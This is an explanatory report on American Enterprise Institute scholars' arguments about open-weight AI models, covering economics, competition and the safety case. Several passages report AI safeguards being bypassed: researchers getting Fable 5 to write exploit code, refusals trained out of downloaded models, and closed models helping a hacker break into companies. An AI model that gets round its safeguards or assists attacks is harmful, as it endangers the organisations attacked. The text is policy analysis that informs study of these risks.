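# American Enterprise Institute scholars on open-source and open-weight AI models

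## What open-weight models are and who writes about them at AEI

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) is a free-market think tank in Washington. Since at least 2024, several of its scholars have written about whether companies that build powerful AI models should let anyone download them, a question that divides the AI industry. They make economic arguments for open release, respond to fears of misuse, and point to the rivalry between the United States and China. The scholars have different specialities and do not agree on every point.

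### Weights, and what a download gives

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very large calculation. The software turns a user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and ends with a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and during training an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them until the model's predictions fit a huge body of text. The finished weights determine what the model does.

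Engineers also call these numbers parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a large hard drive. Running a model of that size takes a rack or more of specialised chips, though smaller models run on a laptop. Copying the file costs almost nothing, whatever the model's size.

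The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Customers send requests through an app or their own programs and get text back over the internet. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models work this way. The developer sets the price, decides which requests to refuse and can change the model overnight. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, it kept customers' data for 30 days so its staff could study attempts at misuse. It also ran classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block any that looks like work on a cyberattack.

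An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Three come up often in this debate: Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024; DeepSeek R1, which a Chinese laboratory released in January 2025; and Kimi K3. Users can run such a model on their own machines without paying a fee per request or sending data to anyone. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further for a new purpose, on records they would never give to an outside company. Tosin Akintola's article in The American Spectator, *American Dominance in AI Starts With Open-Weight Models*, cites Shinsegae, a Korean conglomerate that chose the American developer Reflection AI because open weights would let South Korea "control, audit and evolve" its AI systems on its own terms.

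Anyone who has the file also controls the safety measures. A developer's classifiers run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded model runs without them unless the user sets up something similar. The refusals that the developer trained into the model are part of the weights, so they come with the download, but further training can weaken them. Michael Frank, a visiting fellow at the Wilson Center who strongly favours open models, concedes this in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*. He reports biosecurity researchers' worry that users can strip out safeguards and that released weights "can spread irreversibly", but argues that this does not justify restricting them.

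Releasing a model's weights is irreversible because other people can copy them. A developer can delete the original download page, but the copies stay on other people's disks. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. A licence may forbid certain uses, and a court may enforce it against a company it can find, but the developer has no way to turn the model off. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), a law review article, that open-weight developers therefore cannot obey a rule that requires them to monitor or patch a model after release. California's legislature passed a bill with duties of that kind in 2024, and the governor vetoed it.

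Many people who use open-weight models never download them, because a cloud company runs the model for them. A government could cut off these users by ordering such companies to stop, but it could not cut off someone that way who has a copy and the hardware to run it. A determined attacker is more likely than a casual user to have both.

### Open weights and open source

In the strict sense, an open-source AI model is one whose developer releases the weights, the code, and enough information about the training for outsiders to study how the model was made. OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, meets this standard because the institute publishes the training data and code along with the weights. Kimi K3 is open-weight, while Claude Fable 5 is closed.

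People often use "open-source" and "open-weight" interchangeably, and they disagree about whether that matters. James Landay, who directs Stanford HAI, thinks it matters a great deal. He told the institute that a person who downloads weights still cannot see what the developer trained the model on or why it behaves as it does: "That's not an open model. That's open distribution." His preferred test is the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires the code, the tools and either the training data or an account of it thorough enough to audit. Without those, researchers can't trace a model's cultural assumptions back to its data and can only observe the finished system's behavior.

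Frank takes the opposite view. He argues that weights alone give most users what they want: lower cost, control and the ability to adapt the model. They don't want to rebuild it from scratch. He adds that the training data amounts to the whole scrapable internet plus the outputs of other models, so users would learn little from a copy.

Both are right about different users. A business that wants to run a cheap model on its own servers does not need the training data. Someone who wants to check a model for a hidden flaw, or for a political slant introduced in training, can test the weights at length and still lack the most useful evidence. Open weights therefore only partly support the claim, common among supporters of open release, that openness lets outsiders inspect a model for safety. The Korean firm that hopes to "audit" its AI faces the same limit.

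Nobel and colleagues would drop the split between open and closed. They divide an AI system into eight parts, including computing hardware, data, source code, weights and the people who build it, and argue that each can be open to a different degree, with its own drawbacks and benefits. This is more precise than the usual vocabulary, but governments and most of the people who write to influence them have so far argued almost entirely about weights.

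### AEI and its authors

AEI describes itself as nonpartisan and nonprofit. It takes no institutional positions, and its money comes from individuals, foundations and corporations, not governments. DeSmog, a website critical of AEI's climate policy record, quotes an older AEI page in its profile *American Enterprise Institute (AEI)* as saying that when scholars argue for or against legislation, "they speak for themselves and not for AEI". So a column by one scholar does not commit the others, and scholars can contradict each other without departing from an AEI position.

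Some of the corporate money comes from technology companies. Google's 2025 list, *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, names AEI among the politically engaged groups that receive the largest contributions from the company's US policy team. Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* lists AEI among the organizations that its policy office paid $10,000 or more that year. MapLight, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, reported in 2019 that Facebook, Google and Amazon had all given to AEI the year before. An AEI spokeswoman told MapLight that the institute does not disclose its donors and keeps scholars separate from fundraisers so that the scholars don't know who the donors are.

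Neither Google nor Meta (formerly Facebook) states how much it gave to AEI, and both also fund organisations with very different politics, including the Brookings Institution and the Center for American Progress. Both companies have a stake in open-weight models, since Google gives away its Gemma models and Meta built much of its AI strategy on Llama. Readers may fairly keep that in mind, but nothing in these records ties a gift to a particular argument, and the arguments can be checked against evidence regardless of who funds AEI.

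Mark Jamison, Bronwyn Howell and James Pethokoukis are among the AEI writers who matter most here. Jamison is a nonresident senior fellow who works on telecommunications and on how technology affects the economy, according to *Mark Jamison*, a profile by ITIF, another Washington think tank. He is also a professor at the University of Florida, where he directs a research centre on public utilities, and he once served on Donald Trump's transition team for the Federal Communications Commission, the agency that regulates American telecoms. Howell writes on regulation and on how rules for new technology affect the firms that must follow them. Pethokoukis, whom MapLight identified in 2019 as an AEI fellow, writes on economic growth and technology. He defended large technology companies well before the argument over open models began, calling the antitrust case against Facebook, Google and Amazon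 "astonishingly weak" in a 2018 column.

Those three work mainly on domestic policy, while Ryan Fedasiuk works on foreign policy. He is a fellow who writes on technology and US-China relations, with a joint appointment in AEI's foreign and defence programme and its technology centre, according to the Federalist Society's *Ryan Fedasiuk*. From 2022 to 2024 he advised the State Department on China and was its main point of contact with the Chinese embassy. AEI's *About Us* describes the technology centre's aim as addressing concerns about new technology "without falling into populism and doomerism". "Doomerism" is a dismissive word for the belief that AI may bring catastrophe.

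The scholars' specialties affect what they look for. An economist of regulation will ask whether a rule on model releases raises costs, keeps out small firms or slows investment at home, and so will tend to see a free Chinese model as a cheap input for American business. A China specialist may see the same model as an instrument of a rival state, and may think a restriction is worth having even if it costs American firms money. The two could agree on the facts about a release and still disagree about what Washington should do.

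### What Washington has said and done

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) set out the Trump administration's position on open models. The plan argued that startups can build on them without depending on a closed provider, and that businesses and public agencies can use them with data too sensitive to send to a vendor. It called for the leading open models to be American, partly because they might become standards abroad. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, and proposed to help open models mostly indirectly, such as by making it easier for startups and universities to get computing power.

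The plan is a statement of policy and does not bind any company. Nobel and colleagues point out that it also more or less equates "open source" with "open weight". Landay's objection applies to it in full, because a developer could do everything the plan encourages and still publish nothing about its training data.

Less than a year later, the same administration forced two closed models offline. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable went to the general public with heavy safeguards, while Mythos went to a small group of trusted organisations with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. On 12 June the company received a directive barring all foreign nationals from either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department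 had sent the letter (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published in the days that followed, identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had sent such letters fairly often to block chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, and it came from an administration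 that had boasted of its light touch in an executive order earlier that month.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the US government's directive to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and objected that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's line of open models.

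Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, which concerns one narrow demonstration, not the full abilities of Mythos. But if it holds, the government had cut off a closed American model over something that a Chinese model could also do, and no such letter could restrict the Chinese model.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called this a "fragile truce".

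Both sides of the argument over open weights can cite the episode. Landay took it as a preview of how easily access to a closed model can become a bargaining chip, with customers caught in the middle. A company running its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept its access on 12 June. But the shutdown, repair and return were possible only because Anthropic held the weights. If the flaw had been serious and the model had already been on thousands of private machines, neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department could have done much about it.

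Stanford HAI reported that by August the administration was considering whether to extend its scrutiny to Chinese open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies had by then signed an open letter warning Washington against "premature restrictions" on open weights.

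## Why companies give models away, and what that does to competition

In *Why Give Away a Billion-Dollar AI Model?*, an AEI column of 24 November 2026, Mark Jamison starts with investors who worry about the billions that companies are spending on computing, talent and training.

Jamison had worked on the same question in the spring with Byoungmin Yu, a colleague at the University of Florida. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) argue that openness is an investment. A company gives up income today, outside developers build on its model, and the company uses what it learns from them to improve the next one. They estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so a company that cared only about the short term would open its models less than companies do.

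### Two stages of choice

Jamison and Yu studied 95 open-weight models from five owners: Meta, OpenAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen (part of Alibaba). Their main source was Hugging Face, the website where most developers share models. They counted how many developers built on each model each month from July 2023 to October 2025. They took quality scores and prices from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

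They graded openness themselves, from each model's documentation. A model gets 0, ½ or 1 on each of six criteria: the weights, the licence, disclosure of training data, disclosure of the design, ease of fine-tuning and ease of running it. The average is its openness score. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scores 0.83, and DeepSeek R1 scores 0.42. Llama loses half a point on the licence, which restricts some uses, and half a point on training data, which its documentation describes only in general terms.

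In the first stage of their framework, owners decide how open to make a model. In the second, developers decide which model to build on. Owners think ahead to how developers will react, so it is easier to begin with the developers. A model's appeal to them is:

appeal = A·q + β·O + γ·q·O + α·p + other factors

Here q is the model's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, O is its openness, and p is the cost of using it, which for an open model is mostly the cost of computing. A standard formula turns appeal into market share:

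share = e^appeal ÷ (1 + the sum of e^appeal over all the models)

The 1 stands for developers who choose none of these models. Jamison and Yu estimate A at 11.1, β at 6.5, γ at −14.9 and α at −0.13. Developers therefore like quality and openness and dislike cost, but the negative γ means openness matters less as quality rises. For a model of median quality (0.17), going from 0 to 1 on a single criterion nearly doubles the ratio of developers who choose it to developers who choose none of the models. Above a quality of about 0.43, more openness goes with fewer adopters. Jamison and Yu suggest that the best models are too big for most developers to run themselves, so most would use a cloud service anyway.

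The owner's profit today is:

profit = φ·(number of adopters) − (κ/2)·O² − μ·e^(−z·gap)·O − cost of building the model

The number φ is the immediate value of each adopter to the owner, perhaps as a customer for its cloud services. The κ term is the cost of exposing the model to imitators. The μ term is a further penalty for opening a model close to the frontier, for which the owner could have charged a high price. The "gap" is the distance to the best model.

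Openness also affects the next model:

next quality = ρ·q + θ·E + effect of the next model's size + chance

E is the number of developers who have built on the current model. They produce data, fine-tuning methods and bug reports that the owner can use. θ measures how much the next model's quality rises with each additional developer. It is estimated at 0.0005, so a hundred more developers are associated with a gain of 0.05. Better quality then brings in more developers, and the cycle repeats.

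An owner who takes all this into account keeps opening the model until a little more openness costs as much as it brings in, now and later:

marginal cost = φ·X₁ + ν·X₂

X₁ is the number of extra adopters that a little more openness attracts today. X₂ is that number multiplied by how much each adopter adds to the next model and by how good that model will be, discounted because the gain comes later. ν is the value the owner puts on future quality. Jamison and Yu estimate φ at 0.03, which is not clearly different from zero, and ν at 1,724, with a much smaller margin of error relative to its size.

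Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bit more openness costs a company $100 now and brings in $45 now. Later gains must be worth at least $55 in today's money to cover the shortfall. If they arrive in a year and the company discounts the future at 10% a year, they must come to about $60.

Among model owners, Jamison and Yu find a clear short-term benefit only for Qwen. The short-term estimates for Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

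### How far to trust the estimates

Every model in the sample already has open weights, so the estimates concern why a company moves from fairly open to very open, say by loosening a licence. Jamison's column is about a bigger step, from keeping the weights private to publishing them, and a sample without closed models can't show why a company takes it.

"Less than half" is also the least certain figure in the paper. It appears in the abstract and the introduction, where Jamison and Yu call the estimates preliminary, but not in any of their tables. To estimate what openness costs, they assumed that each adopter is worth 2.5 to the owner today and picked the costs that best fitted the openness they observed. Holding those costs fixed, they then estimated what an adopter is worth today and got 0.03, about an eightieth of what they had assumed. They did not repeat the process until the two figures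 agreed because, they explain, that would be numerically unstable with their data. Starting from 1 or 5 instead of 2.5 changes the numbers a great deal, but the future gains still dominate.

That consistency is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems, because X₂ is X₁ multiplied by the next model's quality and a few other factors. The two therefore tend to move together, and Jamison and Yu admit that this makes them hard to separate. The evidence for the learning effect is also weak, since it rests on 62 pairs of successive models and is significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. The effect is small for a typical model. With the sample's average of 24 developers, it adds about 0.01 to the next model's quality.

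Another problem is that the openness score partly measures model size. A model earns points if people can fine-tune it on ordinary hardware, and small models are easier to fine-tune, so more people do it. The equation for developers' choices does not control for size, so some of their apparent preference for openness may be a preference for small models.

The equations also don't explain why anyone opens a very good model. In the equations, openness brings future gains only by attracting more adopters, and above a quality score of 0.43 it reduces adoption. Opening such a model then hurts its owner both now and later, so the owner should open it as little as possible. Yet the best open model in the sample scores 0.575, so its owner must have had a reason that the equations leave out.

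Jamison and Yu used a simulation only to check their method. They invented a market in which they knew the true values of φ and ν, applied their procedure to it, and recovered both almost exactly. This shows that the second step of the arithmetic works if the theory is right. They simulated no policies, so the paper doesn't show what banning or subsidizing open releases would do.

Another limitation is that the Hugging Face count covers only developers who build on a model in public, so a bank that fine-tunes Llama on its own servers may not show up. Jamison and Yu include customers of closed models only in the group that chose none of the 95 models, and they assume that this group makes up a third of the market. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* describes a very different market, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominate and payments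 for access to models passed $37 billion in 2025, three times the previous year's total.

Popularity on Hugging Face has not matched commercial success. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of 2.2 billion downloads from the site, found that the dominance of Google, Meta and OpenAI there had declined sharply by August 2025. Two of the three were among the world's biggest sellers of AI at the time. Tech Policy Press' *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, by researchers who study these downloads, argues that open models often anticipate where the wider market is going. That may be true of which uses of AI will catch on, but open models are a weak guide to who will make money from those uses.

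### Meta, from Llama to Muse

Jamison and Yu's equations give only slight support to the idea that a company will close its models once openness has won it developers. The gain from extra openness depends on share × (1 − share), which is 0.25 for a model with half the market and 0.09 for one with 90%, so a dominant owner gains less. But developers in the framework choose afresh every month and can switch freely, and the number who built on a model last month has no clear effect on its share this month. An owner therefore has no captive users to exploit. The framework instead predicts that owners will open their weaker models and keep the stronger ones closed.

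In July 2024 Meta gave away Llama 3.1, then its best model, though by late 2026 it was charging for its best one. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the 2024 release in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta had built its business on phones whose rules Apple sets, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He expected Llama to become a standard, as the free operating system Linux had, with outsiders improving the tools around it. Meta would also lose little revenue because, as he wrote in a line that Jamison and Yu quote, "selling access to AI models isn't our business model".

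Meta's hope that outsiders would improve Llama is close to Jamison and Yu's mechanism. Their equations don't include Meta's wish to avoid depending on a supplier, which could justify a release even if the company learned nothing from Llama's users.

Meta then changed course and kept the weights of its first Muse Spark models to itself. The models came from an expensive research group it had set up in 2025 to become competitive again. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough for a home computer, under a permissive standard licence. Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models the same day, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

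Two releases in October show the new arrangement most clearly. On the 12th Meta launched its most capable models, which it offers through a paid service (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later it published the weights of the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, called this a reversal, but Meta had opened only its second-best line and kept the best closed. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks the open model is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and version 1.3 was already out.

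This fits the prediction about quality and has a simple commercial explanation. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, pointed out that companies recoup much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. After that, a company gives up much less revenue by giving the model away.

The rest of Meta's record fits the framework less well. Llama 3.1 was Meta's best model when the company gave it away, and Meta closed its models while it was trying to catch up, when under the framework it should have opened them. It was not closing them to profit from having won the market. The best explanation is that Meta began selling access to models, which Zuckerberg's letter had said was not its business. The openness score would not reflect this change, because Muse Spark Open would get the same half point for its licence as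 Llama 3.1, and Muse Wonder would not be in the sample.

### Prices, entry and dependence

Open weights can bring prices down because they let many companies sell the same model. Any company with enough chips can host the model unless the licence forbids it, and customers can change hosts without changing models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) names seven companies that offered that model on the first day.

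*Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, cites an estimate that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average, and that moving demand to open models could have saved users $24.8 billion in 2025. The figures appear to come from work by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue. In *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Nagle treats the gap as money that organisations lose by overlooking open alternatives. Some surely do overlook them, but a customer who pays six times as much may also be getting better results on hard tasks, or support when something breaks, which would make the real saving smaller.

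Price competition is also weaker among the best models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the four highest-scoring models were closed and the next four open, with the best open model three points behind the leader at 60% of the price. A company that needs the very best model still has few sellers to choose from, while one that can accept slightly lower performance has many more and can use them to bargain.

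The benefit to new companies depends on what they want to make. A startup that builds a medical assistant can begin with a free model and keep using it even if the supplier changes its terms. That addresses much of the concern raised at Brookings that a few model owners will decide which applications succeed. A startup that wants to train and sell its own general-purpose model is worse off, because it must compete with free models from companies that make their money elsewhere.

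Critics of the large technology companies can build on that last point. A firm that sells advertising, cloud computing or chips gains when models are cheap, because cheap models increase demand for its other products. It can give a model away, take revenue from competitors that sell only models, and profit from those other products. An industry letter on open weights that Microsoft (2026) published in August argues that openness creates rivalry among model developers and "across cloud chips, applications, and services". Microsoft benefits from cheaper models because it owns one of the largest cloud businesses, but the argument about rivalry may still be correct.

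Jamison and Yu's paper supports the critics more than one might expect from a free-market scholar. They suggest that companies open their models to compete for "future ecosystem control", and they read the high value of ν as a sign of a winner-takes-all market. They also cite theoretical work by Xu and colleagues in which openness helps rivals so much that companies invest less and society ends up worse off. An economist who admires this kind of competition will see firms spending heavily to serve users better in the future, while an antitrust lawyer may see them taking losses now to dominate later. The paper can't settle which view is right because it doesn't estimate how openness affects prices or consumers.

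Open weights do limit what a winner can do, since an owner can't raise the price of copies that people already have, but a licence can weaken that protection. Lambert reports that companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta to use Muse Spark Open in their products, and that the licence also covers the model's outputs and models derived from it. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only serious violations. Small developers would then have most of the freedom of an open model, while large hosting companies, which have the most power to push prices down, would have to negotiate with Meta first.

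## How AEI scholars answer the safety case for restricting open weights

The safety case for restricting open weights starts from the fact that a developer who publishes them can no longer recall the model, stop users from removing its safeguards or see what they do with it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, concluded in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that releasing a model with strong hacking skills therefore creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

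The lack of monitoring also makes evidence harder to collect. The developer of a closed model can count attempts at misuse and report them, but nobody can do that for a model running on private machines. A short list of known harms may therefore mean that open models do little harm, or that few people have noticed the harm they do.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, accepts that open-sourcing has brought large benefits for most software and AI. It makes a fairly narrow exception for some highly capable models that it expected soon, arguing that "open-sourcing may pose sufficiently extreme risks to outweigh the benefits". CSET, a centre for security and technology research at Georgetown University, quotes this claim in its overview of the debate. Someone can believe the claim and still welcome nearly every open release so far, and a good safety record for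 Llama would not refute it.

British legislators have begun to act on the worry. *Guardrails for growth*, which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published in November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, including the lack of safeguards for irreversible releases and of any power to halt a deployment. The committee acknowledged that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction.

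### Marginal risk and the 2024 finding

Supporters of open models often reply that critics should be measuring marginal risk, because that is what matters for policy. Marginal risk is the risk an open release adds to what people can already do with closed models and other tools. For example, an open model that writes convincing scam emails adds little risk if every closed chatbot will write them too.

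The better the safeguards on closed models, the more danger an open release adds. Suppose 100 people want to use AI for a certain kind of attack, and the safeguards on closed models stop 90 of them. An equally capable open model without safeguards would let those 90 go ahead. If the closed models' safeguards stopped only 10, the open release would add only 10 attackers. The added danger also depends on the victims' defences. If these defeat 95% of attacks, the 90 extra attempts would lead to four or five extra break-ins.

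Two people can agree about what an open model can do and still disagree about its marginal risk, because only one of them trusts the closed companies' safeguards.

President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study open models, and its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on telecoms and internet policy, did the work. On 30 July 2024 the agency concluded that "current evidence is not sufficient" to justify restrictions on models with widely available weights, as O'Brien (2024) reported in *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now*. It also told officials to keep watching for dangers and to prepare to act if the risks grew. The finding was based on the models and evidence of mid-2024, and the agency did not declare open release safe.

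### Bailey on Llama 3.1

Two weeks later, AEI published a column on the same question, John Bailey's *Open AI Models* (2024). Bailey wrote it just after the release of Llama 3.1 and Mistral's Large 2. He described them as the first open-weight models to reach the frontier, which made the question of restriction more pressing.

Bailey cites critics' warnings that open models could enable disinformation campaigns and stronger cyberattacks, and he doesn't dispute them. He adds that hostile states and other groups could use the models to develop military capabilities that only major powers once had. The benefits he lists are faster research, access for small businesses and public agencies, and the chance for outsiders to find flaws and biases.

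He himself emphasizes competition with other countries. Drawing on Mark Zuckerberg's letter about Llama, he argues that closing American models would hurt the United States and its allies more than it would protect them. China is publishing many of its own models, so American restrictions on models near the frontier could slow innovation at home and push other countries towards Chinese technology. He quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wanted developers in allied countries to have open models because exporting technology also exports values.

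Much of this rests on the opinions of two chief executives. Zuckerberg had a model to promote. Altman's support for open models counts for a little more because his company mostly sold closed ones. Neither they nor Bailey offered evidence about misuse. Bailey's claim that outside scrutiny makes models safer also has a gap, because an attacker can keep using the old copy even if an outsider finds a flaw and the developer fixes it.

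Bailey's legal argument has held up less well. In June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Bailey thought the ruling left it uncertain whether federal agencies could require audits of open-weight models or restrict them, and he advised agencies to be cautious. His argument is about who has the authority to decide, which Congress could settle by passing a law. The Commerce Department's 2026 letter to Anthropic also showed that an administration may try to use powers it already has, and a similar order could perhaps stop a company from publishing a model's weights.

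Bailey does not argue against all restrictions on open models. He quotes the NTIA, which declined either to recommend restrictions or to rule them out in the future, and he warns against rules that are "premature or excessively burdensome". His column, written when Llama 3.1 was the best open model, seems to argue for waiting.

### Howell on licences and on sharing the risk

In May 2024, Bronwyn Howell made a broader case for waiting in *Regulating AI*, an interview with James Pethokoukis. He asked her about people who accept most open models but want the government to test and license the most advanced ones before release. Howell answered that most innovation happens at the leading edge, often among students and hobbyists who work with open models because they are free. She said a system built to satisfy the most fearful people would shut out those willing to take risks and prevent much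 of the progress they would make.

She also expected the cost of compliance to leave only the richest companies in the field. She wondered whether regulators might even want that, since a few wealthy firms would serve as "a de facto insurance fund" if something went wrong.

Howell argues that regulators base their rules on the harms they know from older technology. Her example is the rule that a man with a flag had to walk in front of early cars, which came from experience with runaway horses. Because nobody can yet list what new AI models will do, she would gather information first, keep remedies ready and rely on existing laws that deal with harm after it happens. She pointed out that Stanford researchers had counted only 123 incidents of AI causing harm in 2023, a tiny number compared with how much AI was used.

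Waiting is good advice if you can still act later. A legislature that waits a year can pass the same law the following year, but it can't recall a model that a company published in the meantime. A supporter of restriction could accept everything Howell says about uncertainty and conclude that the release should wait instead. Howell could reply that delay also does permanent harm, since some useful tools would never exist. Which harm is greater depends mostly on how bad the worst misuse could be, and a count of incidents from 2023 is almost no help in estimating that.

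Howell concedes an important part of the safety case. She told Pethokoukis that developers of open models may test them carefully but don't necessarily control who uses them afterwards. She concluded that rules borrowed from product safety fit AI badly because they assume a manufacturer controls the whole supply chain. She suggested looking instead at the work of Elinor Ostrom, the economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. The idea is interesting, but fishing communities can usually see who is taking too many fish, and misuse of an open model may be harder to detect.

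Her worry about small developers applies only in part to Senate Bill 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would not have applied to students and hobbyists. But it would have hurt them if companies such as Meta had stopped publishing models for them to build on. Companies might have stopped because the bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, which is harder to promise for a model that strangers can alter. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down, but that was less of an obstacle because it covered only copies they controlled.

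States have since chosen lighter rules. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) examines how California is carrying out its newer law, Senate Bill 53, which passed in 2025. New York and Illinois now have frontier laws as well, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report, describes all three as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these laws amounts to the licensing that Pethokoukis asked about. A company can explain its safety plans and still publish its weights, although it will struggle to report incidents that occur on computers it can't monitor.

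Howell returned to the subject on 4 December 2026 in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, arguing that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing it at the frontier, and that developers "can't—and shouldn't—be expected" to do it alone. Her argument supports adding to frontier regulation, not removing it. Her summary of the column does not mention open weights, but the argument applies to them because the developer of an open model gives up control of it to the user.

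Regulating AI by industry works best for ordinary businesses. A banking regulator can demand checks on automated loan decisions whether the bank rents a closed model or runs a downloaded one. A criminal gang answers to no industry regulator, so these rules affect it only through requirements on its potential victims, such as making hospitals secure their networks. The rules do even less to stop someone who wants help with a biological weapon and works in no regulated industry.

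### Cyberattacks in 2026

The best recent evidence concerns hacking. AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tests, matching each open model to a closed one with similar results, and counting the time between their release dates.

The strongest open model in that comparison was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, in February. AISI also tested whether models could plan and carry out long attacks on simulated company networks by themselves. On one 32-step attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier, in November 2025. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed closed models by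 six to ten months.

AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests, and the simulations had no defenders. It also warned that the open models had only matched closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances. The next open model to set a record, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks in a joint British and American evaluation, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This does not show that the four-to-seven-month estimate was wrong, because a wide gap in performance can go with a short lag in time if the leading models have just improved sharply.

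The same tests support the claim about safeguards. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the study, showed little resistance to harmful requests. They also cost less to use. An attempted attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI services. The tools made them faster and more persistent, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new. The agency judged that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

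Both sides can use this. It shows that cheap open models are already helping criminals, which the NTIA lacked the evidence to say in 2024. But the resold access means some attackers would manage without open models, which lowers the marginal risk of releasing them. Unlike with open models, though, a company can cut off resold access once it finds the reseller.

Closed models have also failed more directly to stop attackers. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026), who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which rarely refused to help. Uren concludes that governments should put less effort into safeguards on models and more into securing networks. This incident is stronger evidence for the AEI scholars' position than anything Bailey or Howell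 cite. But it involves closed models from late 2025, and Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 suggests that safeguards have improved since. If the newer safeguards work well in general, an open model as capable as the closed ones adds much more risk than it would have in 2025.

### From November 2026 to spring 2027

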